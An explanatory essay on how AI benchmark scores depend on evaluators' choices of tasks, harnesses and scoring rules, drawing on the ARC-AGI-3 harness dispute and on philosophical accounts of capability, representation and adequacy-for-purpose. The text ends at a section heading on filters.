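# What AI capability benchmarks represent when evaluators choose the tasks

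## What a benchmark is, and the choices behind a score

An AI benchmark is a fixed set of tasks with a rule for scoring them. Developers, university groups, non-profit organisations and government institutes use benchmarks to compare AI systems, to track progress and to judge whether a system is useful or dangerous enough to need special treatment. The result is usually a single number, such as the percentage of tasks the system solved. Readers tend to treat that number as a measure of what the system can do in general, including on tasks nobody has tried. Whether this is justified depends a good deal on which tasks the benchmark includes and why they were chosen.

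Suppose a university group collects 200 programming problems. Each problem is one task, made up of a description of what a short program should do and unit tests that run the program and check its output. An AI system writes a solution to every problem, 144 of the solutions pass their unit tests, and the group reports a score of 72%. The benchmark is the 200 problems and the rule that a solution counts as correct if it passes its unit tests. The group is the evaluator, meaning whoever chooses the tasks and runs the benchmark. If the group reports this score beside scores on a mathematics benchmark and a reading benchmark, the three benchmarks form a suite.

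The system also needs a harness, which is the software, tools, instructions and budget it uses to attempt the tasks. *Demystifying evals for AI agents*, by the AI developer Anthropic, distinguishes the software that runs and grades the test from the software that lets a system call tools and act over many steps. It points out that testing an "agent" means testing the harness and the language model together.

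A red team would look for ways to make the same system do something harmful or forbidden, such as writing a working computer virus, and would invent new attempts as it went along instead of using the 200 problems. Its members also choose tasks, usually with some idea of who might attack the system and what that person would want.

### The choices in order

At least seven choices lie behind the 72%.

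1. The concept to test. The group might say "programming ability", or something narrower such as writing short functions in Python. The people who build the benchmark decide this first, and anyone who later borrows the benchmark decides it again by using the score as evidence for something.
2. The source of the tasks. The builders can write problems themselves, take them from programming contests, or collect faults that people have reported in real software.
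3. The filters. The builders throw out problems that are ambiguous, too easy or hard to grade, so the 200 may be what remains of a much larger pile.
4. The running conditions. Whoever runs the test picks the harness, the wording of the instructions, the number of attempts and the spending limit. This may be the system's developer, an outside evaluator, or a company that is thinking of buying the system.
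5. The scoring rule. The builders normally settle what counts as a solution, while whoever runs the test often settles how to count repeated attempts.
6. The combination with other scores. The compiler of a suite, an index or a leaderboard decides which results to average and how much weight each one gets.
7. The decision to publish. Whoever holds the result, very often the developer, puts it in a launch announcement or in an appendix, or leaves it out.

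One organisation can make all seven choices, but more often the work is split and an evaluator inherits the early choices from other people. *Automated Evaluation of Large Language Models* (2026), a guide from the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science, whose members are nine countries and the European Union, assumes that outside evaluators will mostly use ready-made benchmarks. It therefore tells them to write down what each benchmark is said to measure, to inspect the tasks by hand where they can, and to state what the concept leaves out. The US standards agency NIST gives similar weight to the early choices. The draft guidance it announced in *Towards Best Practices for Automated Benchmark Evaluations* treats defining objectives and selecting benchmarks as one stage, before running the test and reporting the results.

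The group doesn't make these choices strictly in order, because later choices affect earlier ones. If it wants a computer to do the grading, it will tend to choose problems that a computer can grade, which changes the concept the benchmark measures. The International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science warns evaluators about this pressure.

The scoring rule alone can change a result substantially. Anthropic describes two ways of counting repeated attempts. Under pass@k, a system gets credit for a task if at least one of k attempts succeeds; under pass^k, all k attempts must succeed. If a system has a 75% chance of success on each of three independent attempts, its chance of getting credit is about 98% under pass@3 (1 − 0.25³) and about 42% under pass^3 (0.75³). Both figures are correct, but the lower one is more relevant to a customer who needs the same answer every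 day.

Grading can also go wrong on a single task. Anthropic reports that in one airline-booking task, its system Claude Opus 4.5 found a loophole in the airline's policy that served the customer better than the expected solution, but the grader marked it as a failure.

### Same tasks, two harnesses

The choice of tasks is separate from the choice of running conditions, though the two are easily confused. ARC-AGI-3, for example, comes from ARC Prize, a non-profit that builds benchmarks of abstract puzzles. It consists of small turn-based games without instructions, in which the player has to explore, work out the goal and then reach it. In September 2026, OpenAI's new system had a best score of 62.7% with one harness and 99.9% with another on the same games, according to ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3*.

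What differed was mostly memory. The Standard harness gives every developer's system the same minimal interface, and the system itself must decide what to write down in visible notes and carry forward. The Provider Adapter harness keeps the system's hidden reasoning from one request to the next and compresses long conversations so that earlier work stays available. The two headline scores also come from different settings for how much the system reasons before it acts, so the fairer comparison runs along the rows:

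| Reasoning effort | Standard harness | Provider Adapter harness |
|---|---|---|
| max | 62.7% | 98.6% |
| xhigh | 59.3% | 98.4% |
| high | 54.8% | 99.9% |
| medium | 38.6% | 98.4% |
| low | 17.5% | 98.0% |
| none | 35.2% | 96.7% |

At equal effort, the gap between the two harnesses is never less than 35 points. Astra scored far higher in the Provider Adapter harness with reasoning switched off than in the Standard harness at full effort. The higher scores did not cost more. The 99.9% run cost about $19,000, while the 62.7% run cost about $26,000.

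OpenAI had complained about the running conditions before. In July, its *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) argued that the official harness was holding back an earlier system, GPT-5.6 Sol, and that retaining the model's reasoning and compressing its conversations tripled the score. OpenAI's launch post for Astra, *GPT-6 Astra*, gave the 99.9% figure. Much of the press then compared that number with GPT-5.6 Sol's 7.8%, which came from the Standard harness. The technology site TNW, which had made the same comparison, later explained the mistake in *OpenAI’s AGI number came from a harness, not the model*.

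Both figures are accurate, and ARC Prize now labels and reports both. It regards the Standard harness as the way to compare systems from different developers on equal terms, and the Provider Adapter as the way to find out how well a system does with the memory features its developer built for it. Testing with the Provider Adapter still doesn't show how well a system would do on games that ARC Prize did not build. Astra scored 99.9%, but ARC Prize declined to call it a general intelligence, partly because the games have fixed rules and definite goals and do not represent the open-endedness of the real world. That limit comes from the tasks, so it would remain even if everyone agreed on which harness to use.

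### What it means to say that a system has a capability

A score of 72% describes how a system performed on 200 problems when run in one particular way. Saying that the system can write short Python functions is a claim about a capability, which extends beyond those problems. In *What is it for a Machine Learning Model to Have a Capability?*, the philosophers Harding and Sharadin argue that, roughly, a system has a capability to do something when it would reliably succeed at it if it "tried". The evaluation paper *A Conceptual Framework for AI Capability Evaluations* (2025) adopts this idea as its definition.

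The definition corrects a simpler one, under which a system can do anything it has done once. Harding and Sharadin imagine a program called UNIFORM that ignores its input and outputs random fragments of text. UNIFORM has a tiny chance of printing the right answer to any question, but nobody would conclude that it can do mathematics. A single failure is also weak evidence that a system lacks an ability. Their human example is Kevin, who can tell Ming vases from forgeries but may get one wrong in bad light. Cognitive scientists call the underlying ability competence and its expression on a given occasion performance. *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) gives an example from AI, in which a system that cannot answer a psychological test in the required format may still show the relevant competence in the probabilities it assigns to the possible answers.

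Repeated success can also mislead, which is why the clause about trying is there. Suppose Kevin sorts every vase correctly because he has seen each one before, with its label. He is recognising vases, so his record gives no evidence that he can detect a forgery. Harding and Sharadin give real examples. GPT-4 had largely memorised a set of questions about cause and effect that researchers were using to test it. BERT, an older language model, did well on tests of logical inference largely through shortcuts, such as classifying a conclusion as following from the premises when the two shared enough words.

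A system "tries" to do X, in this sense, when the best explanation of its output is that the system is directed at X. The word implies nothing about intentions. Under the full definition, a system is able to do X if there is some set of background conditions in which it reliably succeeds, across the relevant queries, when it tries to do X.

Harding and Sharadin suggest testing whether a system is trying to do a task by changing the input in two ways. The output should change when the input changes in a way that matters to the task, and stay the same otherwise. For example, a system that answers 57 when asked for 23 + 34 should give a different answer for 24 + 34, but the same answer for "the sum of 23 and 34". A system instructed to reply "57" to everything fails on 24 + 34, so its correct answer to 23 + 34 does not count as an attempt at addition.

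Their protocol therefore has the evaluator generate many queries, run them under several sets of conditions, and discard outputs that fail a predetermined test of whether the system was trying. The evaluator then looks for conditions under which the system reliably succeeds on the rest. In the invented example, suppose that 20 of the 144 correct solutions are memorised and 16 of the 56 failures are refusals to answer. That leaves 124 successes in 164 real attempts, or about 76%. This is close to the original 72%, but it is based only on real attempts. If the evaluator had discarded 150 outputs instead of 36, the remaining 50 would support very little, and Harding and Sharadin advise caution in such cases.

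### Reliably, over what range?

The word "reliably" has no meaning until someone specifies the range of tasks. If an auctioneer only ever hands Kevin vases he has memorised, Harding and Sharadin are willing to say that he can detect forgeries in that job, even though he can't do so with an unfamiliar vase. His skill is the same in both cases, but whether the claim about it is true depends on the range of vases. The required success rate also varies. For a harmful ability such as producing hate speech, one situation in which the system does it may be enough to cause concern.

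A formula in *The Master Key Hypothesis* (2026), a technical paper on transferring abilities between AI systems, puts the missing pieces in plain sight. A capability is present when

$$\mathbb{E}_{q \sim Q,\; p \sim P}\,[\,m(q,p)\,] \ge \tau$$

and when the result also survives small changes of wording. Here Q is a distribution of queries, P a distribution of prompts (the ways of putting a query to the system), m the score on one query with one prompt, and τ a threshold. The left-hand side is the average score over both distributions. Someone has to supply Q, P and τ. With short Python problems as Q and a threshold of 70%, the invented system has the capability. Replace them with repairs to large programs, or raise the threshold to 80%, and it may not, although nothing about the system has changed. The choice of range is therefore part of the claim, and "the system can program" is unfinished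 without it.

The two definitions differ in how they treat running conditions. Suppose the system solves 72% of the problems with one prompt and 40% with another, and the threshold is 60%. If we average over both prompts, it scores 56% and lacks the capability. Harding and Sharadin require only that some set of conditions brings out reliable success, so by their definition the system has the capability. They conclude that a fair comparison should give each system the conditions that suit it best, provided that it is still trying to do the task. By this standard, the Provider Adapter result on ARC-AGI-3 is better evidence of what Astra can do, and the lower score shows how it performs in a restrictive setting.

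A helpful enough harness may account for part of a score. Harding and Sharadin count ordinary supporting software as a background condition, but they treat very complex scaffolding as creating a new system. The Provider Adapter mainly preserves Astra's own reasoning, so counting it as a background condition seems reasonable. ARC Prize also ran Astra in a harness that let it write and execute its own code, and it attributes those results to the system and its tools combined.

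A well-known objection to this kind of definition comes from the philosophers Roderick Chisholm and Keith Lehrer in the 1960s. In an AI version of it, safety training works so well that no prompt ever leads a system to attempt hate speech. It might still be true that the system would succeed if it tried, yet most people would say that the training had removed the ability. Harding and Sharadin accept that the case is a problem, though they are unsure whether "if it tried, it would succeed" is definitely true or false for such a system. One possible repair they offer is to require that the system have some action practically available to it that, if tried, would typically lead it to do X. For a system that produces text, an action's availability depends on how probable the relevant outputs are.

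The repair handles the imaginary case, but someone must then choose how improbable an output has to be before it counts as unavailable. It also gives little help to an evaluator facing a system that keeps refusing, because a hundred refusals could mean either that the ability is gone or that a better prompt would bring it out. Harding and Sharadin think the second is more likely for the training methods they discuss, because a little further training or an adversarial prompt often restores the behaviour.

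Construct validity is the degree to which a test measures the concept it claims to measure. Testing Kevin on Yuan vases is a valid test of his eye for Ming forgeries only to the extent that the two kinds of vase are alike. The target population is the wider set of tasks to which a result is meant to apply. NIST notes that evaluators who report a plain average of question scores may leave it unclear whether that accuracy applies to the benchmark's own questions or to a wider population. The university group's 72% is the observed result on its 200 problems. For short Python problems in general, it is an estimate whose quality depends on how the group found those 200. It may be a poor guide to a professional programmer's daily work.

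## How a selective model can represent its subject

The map of the London Underground leaves out almost everything in London, including the streets and houses. It also distorts distances, because its designers spread out the crowded centre and pulled in the suburbs. Passengers can still rely on it to travel between stations, because it shows the stations in the right order along each line and marks where they can change trains. So a representation can omit most of its subject, and even distort part of what it keeps, and still be accurate for the person using it. The 200 programming problems behind the invented score of 72% also leave out nearly all of programming, and that alone doesn't count against the score.

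Including more in a model would not necessarily help. Lewis Carroll and Jorge Luis Borges both wrote satires in which cartographers draw a map as large as the country and the map is abandoned. A benchmark containing every programming task anyone might set would be similarly impractical, since running it would amount to using the system for real work.

The Underground map misleads people when they use it for something else. A tourist looks at the gap between two stations, decides it is too far to walk, and pays for a train journey that takes longer than the walk would have. The tourist has the same map as the passenger but uses it to judge distance, and the designers gave up accurate distances to make the order of the stations easy to read.

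### Leaving things out and getting things wrong

Philosophers of science study such cases as scientific representation. They use "model" to mean something, such as a scale model or a set of equations, that people investigate to learn about something else, called the target.

Nguyen and Frigg, in *Scientific Representation*, a short book from 2022, imagine someone planning a film stunt in which a car jumps across Tower Bridge while the two halves of the roadway are partly raised. The planner replaces the car with a perfect sphere, takes away the air, and applies Newtonian mechanics. The lowest speed at which the sphere clears the gap is

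$$v = \sqrt{\frac{g\,l\,(1-\cos\alpha)}{\sin 2\alpha}}$$

where g is the acceleration due to gravity, l the length of the bridge and α the angle of the raised halves. For a bridge 60 metres long and an angle of 20°, this comes to about 27 km/h. The model ignores air resistance and the shape of the car, but the gap is under four metres wide and at that speed the air makes little difference. Now suppose that someone misread the angle, and the halves are really at 40°. The gap is then about 14 metres, the car needs about 43 km/h, and a driver who trusts the model lands in the Thames.

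The model with the wrong angle is still a model of the bridge. Nguyen and Frigg insist that what a model represents is a separate question from whether it represents it accurately. In another of their examples, a shipbuilder who has never seen the ship uses an empty barrel as a model of it. The barrel still represents the ship, though inaccurately. Similarly, a programming benchmark whose unit tests reject correct solutions is still a benchmark of programming, and its scores are still about the systems tested. Critics who call such a benchmark meaningless usually mean that it is inaccurate, which its builders may be able to fix.

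### What makes one thing represent another

A model may represent its subject simply because someone declares that it does. The philosophers Callender and Cohen hold that a salt shaker can represent Madagascar if somebody stipulates that it does. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Scientific Representation* (2016) sets out the obvious objection that nobody can learn anything about Madagascar from the salt shaker. A benchmark's title is much like that stipulation. Calling 200 problems a benchmark of programming ability makes clear what they are supposed to be about, but gives no reason to infer anything from the score.

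Similarity seems a better candidate, because people can apply what they learn from a model to a target it resembles, but any two things are alike in some respect. Similarity also normally runs in both directions, while representation does not. A photograph of cracks in an aeroplane wing represents the wing, but the wing doesn't represent the photograph. Restricting the account to relevant similarities solves only some of these problems. Hilary Putnam imagined an ant whose trail in the sand happens to look like Winston Churchill. The ant has never seen Churchill and has not drawn him. The account also leaves no room for bad models, since a model that isn't similar to its target in the relevant respects would not represent it at all.

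Ronald Giere included the model's users in his account of representation. In his formula, agents intend to use a model to represent a part of the world for some purpose, and they specify which similarities they have in mind. If those similarities don't hold, the model misrepresents its target but still represents it. Inaccurate models therefore count as representations, while accidental likenesses, such as a picture an ant happens to trace in sand, do not. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy observes that, on this account, the user's intention makes something a representation, and similarity is one standard for judging whether it is accurate.

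Similarity is still a useful standard for benchmarks because it gives the builders something definite to write down. They might say that their 200 problems resemble a junior programmer's tasks in language and length but differ in that no other code depends on the answers. However, under this standard, even a helpful distortion counts as a misrepresentation. The Underground map misrepresents the distances between stations by spacing them evenly, though this spacing is a large part of why passengers find the map easy to use.

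The structural account fits the map better. Two structures are isomorphic if we can pair their objects one to one so that a relation holds between objects in one structure exactly when the matching relation holds between their partners in the other. If we pair each mark on the map with its station, two marks are neighbours on a coloured line exactly when their stations are neighbours on the real line. On the structural account, this shared pattern makes the map a representation.

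Many of the earlier problems return, though. A pendulum has the same mathematical structure as a certain electric circuit, but neither represents the other until somebody uses it that way. Mathematicians who studied non-Euclidean geometry long before Einstein used it had not discovered general relativity. A model with a mistake in it is not isomorphic to its target, so the account again implies that the model doesn't represent the target. Defenders of the account can add a user, as Giere did, but this has the same drawback as before. They would still have to explain scientists' deliberate distortions, such as treating the sun as a perfect sphere.

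Shared structure does describe one thing benchmarks can do well, which is to rank systems. Suppose three systems score 72%, 60% and 45% on a benchmark, and their success rates in a firm's daily work are much lower but fall in the same order. The scores preserve the order of the systems but not their actual success rates, much as the map preserves the order of the stations but not the distances between them.

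According to Mauricio Suárez, A represents B only if A's "representational force" points to B (roughly, people's use of A directs them to B) and A allows them to draw specific inferences about B. The inferences don't have to be true, so an inaccurate model can still represent its subject. Suárez denies that any deeper explanation is needed. Gabriele Contessa objected that this leaves unexplained where the inferences come from. The objection is serious for benchmarks because people already agree that a score supports some inferences about a system but disagree about which ones.

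Khalifa, Millson and Risjord also put inference first, but they say more about what would justify an inference. The conclusion must answer a relevant question about the target and must follow from the model. The users must have interpreted the model's parts appropriately, and the model's values must come from measurements of the target. Finally, nothing may defeat the inference. For example, discovering that the 200 problems and their solutions were in a system's training data would defeat the inference from a high score to an ability to program. Critics suspect that the account still relies on some prior notion of representation, but its conditions are a reasonable checklist for anyone reading a score.

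### The DEKI account, applied to a benchmark

Frigg and Nguyen's own account describes the step from model to target in more detail. Its name, DEKI, stands for denotation, exemplification, keying-up and imputation. They define a model as an object together with an interpretation. The Phillips-Newlyn machine, for instance, is a system of pipes and tanks, and it became a model of an economy because its makers matched the flow of water to economic quantities and fixed how much money a litre stood for. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy gives the following conditions for a model to represent a target:

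1. The model denotes the target. In other words, it stands for that particular thing.
2. The model exemplifies certain features, which means that it has them under its interpretation and also draws attention to them. A chip on a paint manufacturer's sample card exemplifies its colour. The card is rectangular too, but it does not exemplify being rectangular.
3. The model comes with a key, which associates those features with a set of features that the target might have. The two sets can be the same, but often they are different.
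4. The model imputes at least one feature from the second set to the target.

The key on the Underground map matches colours to lines. Passengers understand that black ink stands for the Northern line and doesn't imply that the trains are black. Other keys require a lot of knowledge. A shipbuilder who tows a scale model through a tank measures the model's resistance, then needs fluid mechanics to calculate the engine power that a full-sized ship will need.

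Frigg and Nguyen developed the account for scientific models, but it also fits benchmark results with little adjustment. The 72% is calculated from one such result, a record of 200 attempts, each marked as a pass or a failure.

The record denotes the AI system that made the attempts. The evaluator has to specify what that system includes, especially the harness, because Astra's results on ARC-AGI-3 depended heavily on which harness was used.

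An evaluator could exemplify many features of the record and has to choose among them. Suppose that 20 of the problems involve calendar dates and that the system failed 15 of those. An evaluator who publishes only the overall pass rate exemplifies that feature and omits the failures on dates. Another evaluator, working from the same record for a customer who runs a booking service, might report the date failures first.

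Next, the reader applies a key to the share of passes. The table gives four possible keys for the same share and what the reader would impute to the system under each.

| Key | What the reader imputes to the system |
|---|---|
| The share of passes stands only for itself. | It solved 144 of these 200 problems in this harness. |
| The share stands for the success rate on new problems from the same source. | It would solve about 72% of new problems of this kind. |
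| The order of two scores stands for the order of two abilities. | It is better at short Python functions than a system that scored 60%. |
| The share stands for the success rate in a programmer's job. | It could do about 72% of a programmer's work. |

The record is almost enough to support the claim in the first row. The claim about new problems also depends on how the builders found the old ones, and the comparison between the two systems depends on whether they ran under similar conditions. The claim about a programmer's job requires evidence that the problems resemble the job in both kind and difficulty, which the record doesn't contain.

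A launch announcement that gives only "72% on programming" is compatible with all four. The developer does not have to claim that the system can do most of a programmer's work. Readers who have no key of their own are likely to use the simplest one, applying the number unchanged to whatever the benchmark's title suggests. This step turns a score on chosen tasks into a general claim, often without anyone writing it down. A shipbuilder who made the same mistake would assume that a liner meets only as much resistance as its scale model, and would order an engine far too small for the ship.

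The step is hard to see partly because it combines two representations. The record stands for the system, and the 200 problems stand for a wider set of tasks. An evaluator can record perfectly how a system handled the problems and still misjudge how well it programs in general because the problems were a poor choice.

Millson and Risjord argue that DEKI cannot separate justified inferences from unjustified ones, and the table supports their argument. An evaluator who openly stated the key about a programmer's job would meet all four conditions and could still be badly wrong. Writing down the key lets other people check it, but they then need a way to decide whether it is good enough.

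### Good enough for what, and for whom

Parker (2020), in *Model Evaluation*, argues that scientists should judge a model by whether it is adequate for a particular purpose, rather than by how accurately and completely it represents its target. The second standard treats a perfect copy as the ideal, which makes some ordinary practices look strange. For example, a modeller may leave out a process she knows to be real to find out how much difference it makes.

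Parker defines adequacy in two ways. In the weaker sense, a tool is adequate for a purpose on a given occasion if using it then achieves the purpose. A climate scientist who reaches the right answer to one question had an adequate model in this sense, even if the same method would usually go wrong on other questions. In the stronger sense, a tool is adequate for a type of use if people who use it in that way are very likely to achieve the purpose. Parker's example is a model of storm surges, the local rises in sea level during hurricanes. It is adequate if forecasters at the US National Hurricane Center, following their usual method in their usual circumstances, would very probably predict correctly whether the water will pass a dangerous level. People who consult benchmarks generally want something like the stronger kind of adequacy, since they will use the AI system more than once.

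The example mentions forecasters, a method and circumstances because a model's adequacy depends on more than its purpose. Parker holds that a model must suit its target, user, method, circumstances and purpose together. A laboratory model can fail because vibrations in the building disturb it. Accurate equations can fail to explain anything to users who find them too complex to follow. A simplification may be harmless with one method of estimating the starting conditions but amplify the errors of another.

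Parker draws a longer example from a study of water policy in the Rhine delta. The researchers wanted to rank possible policies up to the end of this century. Their model had to be reasonably accurate about floods and droughts, run fast enough to compare many policies within a five-year programme, and be simple enough for local interest groups to follow. The researchers couldn't wait for 2100, so they looked for indirect evidence. They checked whether the model put past water levels in a key set of lakes on the correct side of the thresholds for damage, and whether changing the dikes in the model produced plausible reductions in flooding. They concluded that the model was adequate, but Parker notes that they did not explain why passing these particular checks was sufficient.

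A benchmark can likewise be good enough for ranking systems but not for much else. Suppose a firm that maintains payroll software wants an AI system to help with repairs. It looks up three systems' scores on the 200 problems, then gives each system the same 100 repair jobs, drawn at random from its backlog.

| System | Score on the 200 problems | Success on the firm's 100 repairs |
|---|---|---|
| A | 72% | 41% |
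| B | 60% | 30% |
| C | 45% | 18% |

The benchmark ranked the systems correctly, so a firm that wanted only to pick the best one could have skipped the trial. But it was a poor predictor of failures. Applied unchanged, system A's score implied that it would fail at 28 jobs in 100, and it failed at 59.

After seeing this drop, the firm might subtract about 30 points from any published score next time. This could give a fair estimate of the failure rate, but the firm would still not know which repairs to check. System A mostly failed on difficult algorithms in the benchmark, whereas in the payroll software it mostly failed by changing one file in a way that broke another. The firm could not have learned this by adjusting the overall score, because none of the 200 benchmark problems involves a second file.

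Even the ranking is only safe under certain conditions, and it can mislead the firm even if the purpose is still to pick the best system for repairs. The target might change to software in an old language such as COBOL, where the order on Python problems may not hold. A manager who doesn't realise that small gaps can be due to chance might replace one system with another over a single point. The firm might use a worse method and take each score from the developer's own announcement, even though each developer used a different harness. Or circumstances might change because the problems have leaked onto the web and system C has since trained on them.

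Parker would call the firm's trial a direct test, because it samples the kind of use the firm has in mind. The test's strength depends on how many jobs the firm tried and whether they were typical. Direct tests are sometimes impractical. Modellers don't want to wait for a breach at a nuclear reactor to learn whether a model of radioactive fallout works, so they test it on other materials in other places and try to allow for the differences. Good results count for less if the test sites are flat and the reactor stands among hills. Evaluators have to reason in the same indirect way about whether an AI system would help someone plan a real attack.

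Often nobody will know whether a model is adequate for the purpose people care about most. Parker advises looking for an easier purpose that is still of interest. For example, modelers who have no hope of showing that something will happen could try to show that it is possible. Similarly, the payroll firm could give up on predicting failures from the benchmark and use it only to draw up a shortlist.

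### When one group makes the data and another uses it

A benchmark result is, strictly speaking, data, since it records what happened when an evaluator ran a system. Bokulich and Parker (2021) extend the argument to data in *Data Models, Representation, and Adequacy-for-Purpose*. They say that data are representations too, and that people should judge them by what they can be used for.

Their simplest example is a rain gauge that reads 35 millimetres when more rain than that fell, because wind blew some of it past the gauge. A meteorologist can still use the reading to establish that more than 10 millimetres fell. If she needs a better estimate and has records of the wind speed, she can correct the reading, perhaps to 41 millimetres. Bokulich and Parker therefore distinguish data that are adequate as someone actually uses them from data that would be adequate given the resources available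 to that person. The payroll firm's scores were inadequate for predicting the failure rate as the firm used them. After the trial, they may have been adequate given the firm's resources, because it had learned how to correct them.

They also explain why inaccurate data can still support comparisons. To find out whether an asteroid killed the dinosaurs, a scientist needs to know whether the impact and the extinction happened at the same time. If she dates both with one precise method that has a constant error, both dates may be wrong by several million years, but the error cancels when she compares them. It wouldn't cancel if she used two methods with different errors. Similarly, the benchmark could rank the three systems because it overstated all of them by roughly the same amount. The press comparison of Astra with GPT-5.6 Sol could not rely on errors cancelling, because it mixed two harnesses.

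People can even use data for purposes that the people who collected it never considered. NASA's Curiosity rover uses instruments that measure its motion and tilt to navigate Mars without falling over. Kevin Lewis and colleagues recalibrated the readings to estimate how gravity changed as the rover climbed Mount Sharp, which stands inside a crater. They concluded that the rock underneath was too porous to have ever been buried under sediment as high as the mountain, which counted against one theory of how the mountain formed. They could do this because they knew how the instruments worked and what else affected the readings. Bokulich and Parker recommend that a dataset come with a record of its original purpose and every later change.

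Wallis (2026), in *A challenge for adequacy-for-purpose views of data modeling*, argues that adequacy for purpose can fail to be a good evaluative tool when the people who generate data are separate from those who use them. Her example comes from microbiome research, the study of communities of microbes. Such a separation also causes practical trouble in that field. *A cost and community perspective on the barriers to microbiome data reuse* (2025) reports a survey of over 700 microbiome researchers, many of whom had difficulty reusing data because of problems with the accompanying records and with processing.

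Public benchmarks are an obvious test of the objection. A university group that releases 200 problems on the web does not know who will use them. A developer may want to check that a training run went well, a newspaper may want to compare two companies, and the payroll firm wants help with repairs. The group can't work through all these users, their methods and their circumstances in advance. The firm knows its own purpose but may not know which problems the group discarded. Someone who reads the score in a launch announcement is even further removed from the choices behind it, because the developer has also chosen the harness.

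Benchmark builders can answer part of the objection by keeping good records. If they state that they kept only self-contained problems that unit tests could grade, the firm can work out before any trial that the score doesn't measure how well a model handles files that depend on each other. The firm only has to compare that description with its own purpose, so it and the builders don't need to know each other. But builders can record only the choices they noticed making. Some also keep their tasks secret so that developers cannot train on them, and outsiders then have to trust the description.

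Builders can also make some improvements without a particular purpose in mind. Wrong answers in the marking scheme, or unit tests that reject correct solutions, will make the benchmark less useful for nearly every purpose. Bokulich and Parker accept that highly accurate data tend to serve a wide range of purposes, so correcting such errors is consistent with their view. Wallis's objection therefore seems strongest against declaring a public benchmark adequate once and for all at its release. It is weaker against the idea that a person with a definite question should ask whether the score is good enough to answer it.

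### When a selective score becomes misleading

On Parker's view, a model's purpose determines which question matters and how precise the answer has to be, but whether the answer is correct depends on the facts. System A fails at 59 of the firm's 100 repairs, and a person who claims that it fails at only 28 is wrong whatever the claim is for. A model used for prediction is adequate only if its predictions are correct, and Parker allows that accurate representation can itself be the purpose.

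That is a good reply if the purpose is to find something out. But the developer of system A may want to sell it. Parker defines a tool as adequate for a purpose if using it achieves that purpose, so a benchmark that flatters the system may be very adequate for selling it. In a footnote, Bokulich and Parker ask whether aims such as misleading or manipulating people should be ruled out, but they set the question aside by assuming ordinary scientific purposes. Readers of published benchmark scores have to face it, because the publisher's purpose often differs from theirs.

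Every benchmark score is selective, because the tasks leave out part of the subject, but not every score is misleading. A score is misleading if people who read it in a way the publisher could reasonably have expected will come to a false conclusion. Suppose the developer has also tested system A on repairs to existing software and knows that it succeeds at about 41% of them, but announces "72% on programming" and doesn't mention the repairs. Nothing in the announcement is false, but the payroll firm may plan its staffing around 28 failures in 100. If the developer had written "72% on self-contained Python functions; success on repairs to existing software is much lower", the problems and the score would have been the same, and the firm would have known to run a trial.

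A publisher can mislead people in this sense without meaning to, by giving a benchmark too broad a title. No evaluator can foresee every foolish reading, so their responsibility must have some limit, but "could reasonably have expected" is a vague one. It also makes whether something is misleading depend on the audience. The London Underground map may mislead a visitor who uses it to judge walking distances, but a Londoner knows not to use it that way. The designers could help the visitor without redrawing the map by printing a few walking times between central stations.

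## How tasks are chosen for a benchmark

The university group got its 200 problems by deciding where to look, picking some of the problems it found and throwing others away. Each step can push the score above or below the system's success rate on the target population, the wider set of tasks that readers care about. A step raises the score if it favours tasks that are easy for the system and lowers it if it favours hard ones. Often the direction is unknown, because nobody has tested the system on the tasks that the builders left out.

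### The pool

SWE-bench, for years one of the most widely reported programming benchmarks, draws its tasks from an unusually well-defined pool of reported faults that programmers had already repaired in 12 open-source Python projects. A system receives the fault report and the project's code from before the repair. It passes if its changes satisfy hidden tests, some of which came with the human repair. Epoch AI, a research institute that tracks progress in AI, notes that the pool contains only repairs that the projects' maintainers accepted. This gives every task a working solution but excludes faults that nobody managed to repair. The tasks are therefore probably easier than the full range of reported faults, which raises scores.

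Benchmarks that reuse human exams inherit choices that exam writers made for human candidates. *Measuring what Matters* (Bean, Kearns and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of AIME, a mathematics competition that forbids calculators and so uses numbers that are easy to handle on paper. Language models struggle with arithmetic on larger numbers, so a good AIME score may overstate how well a system would do on calculations whose numbers were not chosen to be easy.

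Bean and colleagues had 29 experts review 445 papers that introduced language model benchmarks at six leading AI conferences. Builders wrote new tasks by hand for 43.3% of the benchmarks, reused tasks from existing benchmarks for 42.6%, and generated tasks with a language model for 31.2%. These shares overlap because most builders combined several sources. For 7.7% of the benchmarks, builders took every task from one other benchmark.

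A builder who reuses tasks from an earlier benchmark inherits that benchmark's selection, including any mistakes in it. Reused tasks are more likely to have appeared in a system's training data, which raises scores. Whether reuse otherwise raises or lowers scores depends on the original benchmark.

The reviewers also found artificial tasks in 40.7% of the benchmarks, and 28.5% used only artificial tasks. One benchmark, for example, has systems read invented conversations and answer questions about what each speaker believes. Fewer than 10% of the benchmarks used complete real-world tasks, such as writing a database query that somebody has asked for. Without a comparison against real conversations, nobody can say whether an invented one is easier because it contains only what the question needs, or harder because its author was trying to be tricky.

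These percentages are rough because two reviewers who read the same paper agreed only moderately (0.52 on a scale where 0 is chance agreement and 1 is perfect agreement). The survey also stops at 2024 and omits benchmarks that companies released without peer review.

### Sampling from the pool

Bean and colleagues sort the ways of drawing tasks from a pool into four methods. Many builders used more than one.

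| Method | How the builder picks tasks | Used at least in part | Used alone |
|---|---|---|---|
| Targeted | Defines a space of tasks and deliberately selects from it | 55.2% | 17.5% |
| Criterion | Takes tasks that satisfy stated rules | 46.2% | 10.8% |
| Convenience | Takes whatever is readily available | 39.3% | 12.3% |
| Random | Defines a space of tasks and draws from it by chance | 17.1% | 7.0% |

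Random sampling doesn't systematically raise or lower scores. If the university group draws 200 problems at random from 5,000, a model's score on the 200 may be a few points higher or lower than its score on all 5,000 would be, but only by chance. Random sampling can't fix a flawed pool, however. If none of the 5,000 problems involves a second file, none of the 200 will either.

With convenience sampling, the direction of the bias is usually unknown because the builder has not said what population the tasks are drawn from, so there is nothing to compare them with.

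Targeted sampling can distort a score even when the builder does it well. In the earlier example, 20 of the group's 200 problems involve calendar dates, and the system solved only 5 of those. The group might have included that many to test dates properly. But if dates come up in only 2% of the problems programmers meet, the benchmark gives them five times their usual weight. The system solved 139 of the other 180 problems, or about 77%. Weighting the two kinds by how often they occur raises the overall score from 72% to about 76%. The group can make this correction only if it knows how common date problems are, and nobody has measured such frequencies for most kinds of work.

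### Filters for grading, cost and clarity

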